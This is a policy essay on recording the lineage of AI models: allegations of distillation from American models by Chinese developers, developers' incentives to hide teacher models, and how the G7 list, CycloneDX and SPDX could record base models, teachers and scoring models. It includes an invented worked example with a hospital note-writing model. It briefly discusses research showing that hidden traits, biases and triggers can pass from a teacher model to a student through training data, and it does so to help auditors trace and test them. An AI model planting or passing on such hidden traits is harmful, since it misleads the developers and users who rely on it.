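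### Embarrassment, Chinese models and copyright

Both VentureBeat and The Decoder suspect that Cursor had commercial reasons for not naming Kimi. VentureBeat attributes Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation to its image as an AI research company. The Decoder thinks naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor couldn't build a leading model by itself. Both outlets are inferring Cursor's motives from the outside, and Sanger described the omission as a mistake.

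Many other companies have to decide what to say about using a Chinese base model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. VentureBeat argues that in March 2026 an American company had few good alternatives for a product like Composer, because Google's open-weight models were too small and OpenAI's had a reputation for responding poorly to heavy further training. A company can have sound technical reasons to choose a Chinese base and still worry that customers will object.

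Security rules give developers another reason to leave ancestry out. If the Pentagon excludes Chinese AI, a contractor whose model is built on Qwen loses the sale if it says so, but may keep it by leaving the field blank. Sanctions could go further than a procurement ban. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that imposing blocking sanctions on Chinese AI companies would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on their open-weight models. So far the Trump administration has tried to avoid this. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration supports open-weight models but objects to the way the Chinese company Moonshot allegedly trained one of its models.

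Copyright gives developers a reason to be vague about data as well as models. An author who suspects a company trained on pirated novels has a much stronger case if the company names the dataset. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American companies complaining about distillation also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training data.

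### The dispute over distillation

Naming a teacher model is also risky because using it may have broken a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, summarises these terms and notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

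The public dispute grew in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's terms and its restrictions on access from China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, based largely on its own records, which outsiders can't check. It also accepted that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading developers routinely use it on their own models. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks the same month.

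Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, so a lineage record that listed only the models that wrote training text would have left Claude out. It also says that MiniMax switched nearly half of its queries to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. If a record listed only "Claude", an evaluator would not know which version's flaws to look for.

The White House took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the government would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of "attackers" and authorise sanctions against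 them, Just Security reports. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios contrasted "legitimate AI distillation" with the "large-scale, covert" kind, which suggests that openness might count in a developer's favour, although the published quotations include no promise of leniency for companies that admit to distillation.

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA alleged in a joint advisory that distillation formed "the core" of six companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies said that DeepSeek had generated training data with four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Grok 4, and that Moonshot had distilled 18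 American models to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, they have published part of these models' lineage, which the developers had good reason to leave out.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that the ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the advisory gave no evidence for its accusations.

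The ministry mainly argues that distillation is normal, which the American agencies and Anthropic already accept. Their main objection is to the alleged use of fraudulent accounts and the alleged breach of terms, and the ministry's reported comments include only a general denial of these. But the public has little independent evidence of what any of the six companies did with the outputs.

In November, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China. Several of the papers openly name American models as teachers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and having GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750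 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had generated training material for small Qwen models with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

These papers show that developers sometimes name a teacher model whose owner might object. Researchers have to describe their data to get a paper accepted, and they may have thought the risk was small. But the papers Reuters describes all came out before the White House memo. An Alibaba researcher who writes the same sentence now could be supplying evidence for a sanctions list.

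People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Chan testified to a House committee that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese companies.

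An evaluator can test for inherited traits without settling that argument. Conmy's experiments passed traits between model families using about 20,000 answers, and the smallest campaign that Anthropic alleges was more than seven times that size. A commercial developer would mix the answers with far more data, which might weaken the effect, but the alleged campaigns are large enough to justify a test.

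The dispute also affects Composer 2. CyberScoop's account of the advisory mentions Kimi K2 and K3 but not K2.5. If K2.5 also learned from Claude, then Composer 2 did too, indirectly, and Cursor could have filled in its own record accurately without knowing about the connection to Claude.

### Getting an honest answer

A developer that names a teacher model may be admitting that it broke the owner's terms of use. The owner could then sue or cut off access, and a government could impose sanctions. Leaving the name out is much less risky because outsiders usually struggle to identify a teacher. The ancestors that matter most for hidden traits in training data are therefore among the least likely to appear in a voluntary record.

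Even cautious companies may stay silent. In the earlier example, a medical company trained its note-writing model on 40,000 notes from another firm's hosted model. Its lawyers may not know whether the product "competes" with that firm's, so the safest advice would be to say nothing.

A simple calculation shows what a regulator is up against. Suppose that telling the truth costs the developer an amount *L*. If it lies, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. It then pays *L* plus a fine *F*. A developer that cares only about money will tell the truth if

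*p*(*L* + *F*) > *L*, which means *F* > *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*

In an invented example, if naming a base model would cost $1 million and outsiders have an 80% chance of identifying it anyway, a fine of just over $250,000 is enough. If naming a teacher would instead cost $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to exceed $90 million. Real companies also care about their reputations and obeying the law, but the difference between the two cases is large. A regulator can reduce it by lowering *L*, raising *F* or raising *p*.

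A safe harbour would lower *L* by protecting developers that honestly declare their teachers. For example, a law could stop a teacher's owner from using a lineage filing as evidence in a lawsuit but still let the owner sue using its own records. Just Security proposes a safe harbour for a different purpose, to let AI companies share information about distillation attacks without breaking antitrust law. A safe harbour for developers that declare their teachers would be harder to pass, because Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably object that it helped competitors who had broken their terms. Its reach would also be limited, since a European law could not keep a Chinese company off an American sanctions list.

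Confidential filing also lowers *L*, by keeping the teacher model's name from customers and from the model's owner. It works only if the developer trusts whoever receives the filing. Under the House bill, the US Commerce Department would help decide which companies to put on a trade blacklist, so a Chinese developer would be foolish to send it a list of American teacher models. The European Commission already asks for many of the same names in its template for public summaries, so filing confidentially there would keep less secret, even though the Commission may seem a safer recipient.

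Penalties raise *F*, though perhaps not by enough. Under the AI Act's 3% ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, a company would need annual turnover of about $3 billion to face a fine of $90 million. If the law punishes only deliberate lies, large fines can also give a developer a reason to buy training data from a contractor without asking which model wrote it. Lawmakers could require developers to ask and to keep the contractor's answer.

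Outside testing raises *p*. Tests for teacher models usually only rank the likely candidates, which might justify an investigation but not a fine. The teacher's owner has better evidence in its query records. Anthropic says it matched MiniMax's activity to MiniMax's public product plans. But query records can't show which model was trained on the collected outputs, and the owner is a competitor with an interest in the result. An independent auditor who could read the developer's training files and invoices would be more reliable.

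A record could also let developers mark a teacher's name as withheld, as the 2026 minimum elements allow for software components. If only companies that broke a contract used this option, using it would reveal the breach, so they would leave the field blank instead. The option is safest for developers when many companies also use it to protect ordinary trade secrets, because withholding a name then reveals nothing about any one of them. But with so many names withheld, the record is of little help to evaluators.

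Regulators may not need developers to disclose their use of the most popular teacher models. They could instead publish a list of known problems in those models, such as the false denials that Conmy found in a Qwen model, and have every large developer test for all of them, whatever ancestry it declares. Such a list would be practical for perhaps a few dozen widely used models, but it would miss a flaw in an obscure teacher that only one company had used.

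## What auditors and regulators would need in a lineage record

A regulator trying to find the students of an obscure teacher model would need records that name the teacher in a machine-searchable form. The closest thing to an official specification is the G7's May 2026 "SBOM for AI" guidance, which Friedman and Leiserson consider too open-ended to serve as a minimum.

### Where ancestry appears in the G7 list

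The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which drew up the voluntary list with the European Commission, sorts its elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, such as its author, version and signature |
| System | 9 | The whole product, including its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, fingerprint, training and licence |
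| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, provenance and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known flaws |
| Performance | 2 | Security and operating metrics |

That makes 50 elements, though Friedman and Leiserson give the total as 48. Lineage has no element of its own and shares the "Model description" field with the model's abilities and limitations. The working group gives examples of what to include: the models used for fine-tuning or distillation and any known derivatives. These examples cover teacher models, which the memo's definition of lineage doesn't mention. But they are only illustrations, so a developer could write "adapted from an open-weight model" without naming the model.

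For synthetic data, the developer gives "the methods used to create it" under "Dataset provenance". The developer could meet this requirement by writing "We prompted a large language model", without naming the model. Another element covers the software the developer used to create, modify or maintain a dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools. A model is software, so a conscientious developer could name a teacher or scoring model there, but the working group doesn't ask for one.

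The metadata cluster also has a field for whether one component includes another or is "largely derived" from it, mainly to record adapted copies of software. This field suits a fine-tuned model better than a student model, and "largely" would exclude a teacher model that generated a tenth of the student's training data.

The working group wants suppliers to connect these records to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. A scanner can match a name much more reliably in a fixed field than in a paragraph.

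### The same information in CycloneDX and SPDX

Version 1.7 of CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, became an international standard in December 2025 with Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

A CycloneDX record has a "pedigree" section for a model's ancestors and known descendants. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends using it for models made by fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning or adding adapters. Its examples don't include distillation. A sample record for a Llama model released by the company Unsloth lists Meta's original as the ancestor. The entry gives no version for Meta's model, and only free-text descriptions indicate how Unsloth changed it.

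Another sample covers a medical model and two public datasets. The name of one dataset, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, refers to a language model (Mistral) and a model that ranks answers (PairRM), but the sample doesn't list either as a model. It also gives both datasets the same name, apparently by mistake, so readers can tell them apart only by their identifiers.

SPDX, the other main format, treats a product as a set of items joined by links, and its *RelationshipType* defines 59 types of link. A developer can record that a teacher "generates" a dataset and that a student is "trainedOn" it. Software can follow those two links from teacher to student, so SPDX handles ordinary distillation better than CycloneDX's pedigree does. But SPDX would record a fine-tune, a merge and a compressed copy the same way, as "descendantOf" their base.

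SPDX is adding types of link as it expands into areas such as hardware, services and safety. SPDX (2026) released a test version of SPDX 3.1 in January and warned that some features may change. Bennet (2026) counts 76 types of link in this version. SPDX's AI-specific fields include the model's area of use, energy consumption and limitations.

| What an auditor wants to know | G7 list | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
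|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An example of lineage under "Model description" | An "ancestors" entry | A "descendantOf" link |
| How the developer changed it | "Model training properties", often a link to other documents | Free text in the guide's sample | No specific link |
| Teacher that wrote training text | An example of lineage under "Model description" | Not among the guide's examples | "generates", then "trainedOn" |
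| Teacher that supplied probabilities or scores | The same example, if the developer counts this as distillation | Not among the guide's examples | Only general links, such as "hasInput" and "usesTool" |

### A graph with labelled links

Neither format would need a complete redesign. An auditor needs a graph in which each link runs from an earlier model to a later one and is labeled with how the earlier one contributed. Five labels would cover most cases.

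| Label | What the developer did | What an evaluator can do with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Started from weights | Loaded a model's weights, then fine-tuned, adapted or compressed them | Compare the weights to check the claim, test for the base's known flaws, and use tools made for that base |
| Merged | Combined the weights of several models | Test for each parent's flaws, and perhaps remove one parent |
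| Trained on outputs | Trained the student on text, code or images that a teacher produced | Test for the teacher's known traits, even if the student has a different base |
| Trained on probabilities | Trained the student to match a teacher's probabilities, whoever wrote the text | Test for the same traits, and for hidden triggers that rarely pass through text |
| Filtered or scored by | Let a model choose which examples to keep or which answers to reward | Test for preferences that the model could have applied in choosing |

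The record also needs to list datasets and connect each one to the models trained on it with a "trained on data" link. If every link were labelled "derived from", an evaluator would see that two models were related but not know whether to compare their weights or test their behaviour.

Each link also needs some details, and each of these answers a different question.

| Field | Question it answers |
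|---|---|
| Exact version | Is this the ancestor with the flaw, or another model with the same name? |
| Fingerprint | Is this file an exact copy of the one that researchers tested? |
| Amount of data | Did the student see a few hundred of the teacher's answers or a few million? |
| Training stage and order | What came afterwards, and can the developer undo this step without repeating the rest? |
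| The teacher's own base model | Did teacher and student start from the same weights, which makes transfer much more likely for some kinds of data? |
| Confidence | Does the claim rest on a training log, a statistical test or somebody's memory? |
| Who attests | Who is responsible if the entry is false? |

A lineage record has to identify the model version more precisely than "Qwen2.5", which covers several separately trained models. Customers of a hosted model have no file to fingerprint, so its record would have to rely on the developer's version name and the dates of use.

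A lineage record should show the basis for confidence in each claim, not just a percentage that the developer makes up. An auditor can check a base model by comparing weights, but may have only the developer's word for the name of a teacher model. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released* describes "citations", which state where each piece of information came from and who is responsible for it. The format's developers planned to go further in version 2.0, due in fall 2026. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, each conclusion will come with its method, evidence, date and author, and a supplier and an independent auditor will be able to record opposite conclusions about the same flaw in one document. A regulator could use the same feature when a developer's account of a model's ancestry conflicts with a provenance test.

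### A worked example

The hypothetical company that sells a model for writing up hospital visits can serve as an example, with all names invented. Its model, WardNote 2, is based on Alder 1.1, an open-weight model. Another firm's hosted model, Quillon, wrote 50,000 sample visit notes for it, and the company's own unreleased model, Sieve, discarded the worst 10,000. The company also used ClinicTalk, a public dataset of conversations between doctors and patients, and then merged in PlainSpeak, an adapter that a volunteer had made to help Alder explain things simply. A hospital has since fine-tuned WardNote for its heart clinic.

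| From | To | Label | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1.1 | WardNote 2 | Started from weights | Fine-tuned all weights; fingerprint matches the public file |
| Quillon, March 2026 version | WardNote 2 | Trained on outputs | 40,000 notes, during fine-tuning |
| Sieve | WardNote 2 | Filtered or scored by | Discarded 10,000 of Quillon's notes |
| ClinicTalk, version 2 | WardNote 2 | Trained on data | 60,000 conversations, during fine-tuning |
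| PlainSpeak | WardNote 2 | Merged | At half strength, after fine-tuning |
| Alder 1.1 | PlainSpeak | Started from weights | Adapter |
| ClinicTalk, version 1 | PlainSpeak | Trained on data | 80,000 conversations |
| Name withheld by Quillon's developer | Quillon | Started from weights | No details |
| WardNote 2 | Heart-clinic model | Started from weights | Fine-tuned all weights |

The company wrote the first five entries. The two about PlainSpeak come from the volunteer's record, the one about Quillon from its developer's, and the last from the hospital's.

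#### A flaw in the teacher

Suppose researchers discover that the March version of Quillon favours one manufacturer's drugs. An evaluator with access to all of these records would do the following:

1. Search for that version of Quillon. There is one link, to WardNote 2.
2. Follow the links onwards from WardNote 2. They lead to the heart-clinic model, whose developers have never used Quillon.
3. Read the details. WardNote learned from 40,000 of Quillon's notes, twice as many answers as Conmy used to pass traits between model families. Nobody outside Quillon's developer knows its base, so the evaluator can't tell whether it shares one with WardNote.
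4. Test both models for a preference among drugs, and mark them "under investigation" until the results arrive.

A flat list of WardNote's components would include Alder and perhaps PlainSpeak, but not Quillon, because the finished model runs without it. Adding the name "Quillon" to the list could mislead a hospital. WardNote never contacts Quillon, but the hospital might conclude that it sends patients' details there. If the hospital heard that Quillon's developer had replaced the biased version for every customer, it might also assume that the problem was over, even though the replacement doesn't remove what WardNote has already learned.

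#### A recalled dataset

Now suppose the publisher of ClinicTalk finds 300 real patients' records in version 1 and withdraws it. Version 2, a later release with different conversations, contains none of those records.

If a flat list named "ClinicTalk, version 2", the hospital would conclude that WardNote was unaffected. If it gave only "ClinicTalk", the entry would prompt concern, but the company would check its own 60,000 conversations and find nothing wrong. In the graph, a search for version 1 leads to PlainSpeak, then through the merge to WardNote, and then to the heart-clinic model.

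The order of the steps shows what the company can do about it. If *F* stands for WardNote's weights after fine-tuning and *A* for the changes in PlainSpeak, the merged weights are

*W* = *F* + 0.5*A*

The company merged PlainSpeak last, so it can remove it without repeating any training, either by subtracting 0.5*A* or by going back to a saved copy of *F*. If it had merged PlainSpeak first and fine-tuned afterwards, the fine-tuning could have built on what PlainSpeak had learned, and subtracting 0.5*A* would not reliably remove PlainSpeak's effects. The hospital has this problem because it fine-tuned a model that already contained PlainSpeak. It would need to redo its fine-tuning, starting from the repaired WardNote.

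### Who should see each field

Since European rules already make many developers publicly name any teacher model that is on the market, a tiered record could begin from there.

| Information | Public | Customers who build on the model | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and merged parents | Name and version | Name, version and fingerprint | Everything |
| Public datasets | Name and version | Name, version and fingerprint | Everything |
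| Private datasets | General description | General description and any restrictions on use | Name, source and access for inspection |
| Teachers on the market | Name | Name and version | Everything |
| Unreleased teachers and scoring models | That the developer used one | The same, plus notice of relevant flaws | Name, version, role and base |
| Amounts of data, and order of steps | No | Only what they need for a repair | Everything |
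| Missing entries | Whether unknown or withheld | The same | The reason |
| Confidence and who attests | For every entry they can see | For every entry they can see | For every entry |

For WardNote, the public would learn about Alder, PlainSpeak, ClinicTalk and Quillon, and that an unreleased model had filtered some of the data. Hospitals would also learn which version of Quillon the company used. Only the regulator would learn about Sieve and the number of notes.

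The hardest choice is whether to publish Quillon's name. Publication would help researchers find Quillon's student models, but it would also let Quillon's developer identify whom to sue. A legislature could instead require that the name be disclosed only to the regulator, which would then need a searchable register and staff to use it.

Developers shouldn't have to write three separate records, because CycloneDX 2.0 is meant to offer "perspectives", which show each audience the parts of a document that concern it. OWASP CycloneDX presents these as a way to serve different industries from one file, not as a way to keep secrets, so a developer would still need to remove confidential entries before sending the file to customers. OWASP CycloneDX has also designed a way for customers to ask a supplier's system a single question and get a single answer. A hospital could use something similar to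 ask whether WardNote had learned from the March version of Quillon without seeing the rest of the record.

### Which ancestors count, and how far back

A rule that exempted ancestors contributing less than, say, 1% of the training data would exclude most of the teacher models that matter. Conmy's student models learned from about 20,000 answers, or 10 million tokens assuming 500 tokens each. A base model might have trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the answers would make up one part in 1.5 million of the student's training data. A small amount of data late in training can evidently change a model's behaviour, though the same answers might have no effect if they were scattered through pretraining.

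It would be more practical to base disclosure on the developer's choices. A developer would list every model whose weights it loaded, and every model that it or a contractor used to produce training text, probabilities or rewards. It would not have to identify every chatbot whose writing appeared on a scraped web page, which nobody could do. The threshold for listing could be higher for models that only filtered the data, because developers use many small programs to remove duplicates or detect a page's language, and the evidence that a filter's choices can pass on a trait is still weak. The company would list Sieve, because it judged the quality of the notes, but not a program that removed blank ones.

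A regulator also has to decide who must keep a record. Anyone who publishes a derivative could reasonably name its immediate parents and pick a label for each link, which takes a few minutes. The full set of fields could apply only to companies with many users, or to products in areas such as medicine where a hidden bias could injure someone. These two tiers would still have caught the recalled dataset if the volunteer who made PlainSpeak had named ClinicTalk and its version. A threshold based only on computing power would have exempted the volunteer, and probably the company too.

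ClinicTalk version 1 is two links away from WardNote, so a record listing only WardNote's parents would have omitted it. But copying every model's full ancestry into its record would be wasteful. If every model had two parents, a complete record going back ten generations would list 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 ancestors, though in practice many of them would be duplicates.

The developer can instead describe only its own steps and link to the parent models' records for the rest. For ordinary software, CISA and its partners accept either one large SBOM or separate linked ones. CycloneDX also supports links. In a sample from OWASP CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, the entry for a speech model's ancestor links to that ancestor's own record and to a second file on how its developers made it.

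Linked records fail if a parent's record disappears. When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, for example, it also removed the official description. Developers should keep a copy of each parent's record as it was when they used the model, and that copy's fingerprint. If a parent never had a record, developers should say so and write down whatever they know about the parent.

### Gaps and updates

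A lineage record should distinguish unknown entries from withheld ones, as CISA's 2026 minimum elements do for software. It also needs an explicit "none" for a model trained from scratch without a teacher model. The G7 list includes an instruction to mark a missing model version or fingerprint as unknown, but has no such instruction for lineage.

A gap can also come from further up the chain. The company doesn't know what Quillon's base is, but Quillon's developer does. Recording who withheld the information lets a regulator ask the right company. Friedman and Leiserson would also have companies record models that unknown people have modified in unknown ways, a description that would fit many files on a public hub.

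These distinctions affect what a search can return. Suppose researchers find a flaw in Bramble, another base model that isn't in the example. For Quillon, the search should return "no known link, one ancestor unknown" rather than "not related", because Quillon might be built on Bramble. An evaluator can treat a missing name as evidence of no relationship only if the developer has declared the list complete. CycloneDX has a marker of this kind, which the guide uses to show that a record lists all of a model's files. A developer could make the same declaration about ancestors, and would then be responsible for any that an auditor found missing.

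Every new set of weights, including a merge or compressed copy, should have its own record, because each can change how the model behaves. An existing version's record should change only to correct a mistake or fill a gap. The G7 list already has fields for a record's version and the date of its last change, so a customer can tell when its copy is out of date. Developers should also keep the old versions of lineage records. Otherwise a company could quietly delete a teacher model's name after researchers found a problem with that model.

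A list of descendants is harder to keep up to date. CycloneDX lets a developer list the derivatives it knows about when it writes the record, but the list becomes incomplete as soon as somebody publishes another. Alder's developer would probably never hear about WardNote. It makes more sense for each developer to name its model's ancestors and for a hub or regulator to reverse the links, so that a search for Alder finds every record that names it.

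### Cost

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what such a record would cost, but the example shows roughly how large it would be. If the company followed the G7 list for one model and two datasets, it would fill in 60 entries: 27 about the record, system, infrastructure, security and performance, 13 about the model, and 20 about the data. Quillon might appear in only one or two of them, as free text. The company's own part of the labelled graph has five links with up to seven fields each, or at most 35 entries. The graph would add to a general AIBOM rather than replace it, though some names and fingerprints would appear in both.

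Most of those entries take little effort to record if the company writes them down during training. Quillon's version is in the script that requested the notes, and the number of notes is in the file. Finding the same facts two years later, after the engineers have left, could be slow or impossible. Information from other people is likely to take more work, since the company might have to write to the volunteer who made PlainSpeak or ask a data contractor which models its staff used. Fingerprinting 40,000 notes is easy, but Friedman and Leiserson point out that fingerprinting is difficult for very large datasets and for collections that keep changing.

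Software can fill in some of a lineage record. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and dataset parts of SPDX, describes a tool that builds a record from a model's code, user guides and pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, and flags inconsistencies between them, for example about the licence. Ajibode and colleagues found that when developers adapt a model, they tend to remove general settings from its configuration file and add settings for the new task. A hub could use such changes to suggest a label when somebody uploads a model, and the uploader could confirm or correct it. But neither method would find a teacher like Quillon unless the company had mentioned it somewhere, because a hosted teacher needn't leave any trace in the student's files.

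The record also creates work for the people who use it, because every match leads to a test and a popular teacher could have thousands of students. The amount of data, the stage of training and the teacher's own base all help an evaluator decide which students to test first. Leaving those fields out would save developers some work but could greatly increase evaluators' work. If a regulator had to start with fewer fields, it could require the label, the exact version and the name of whoever attests to the link. Those three would have been enough to find every affected model in both searches, but not to decide which to test first or to see that the company could simply subtract PlainSpeak.
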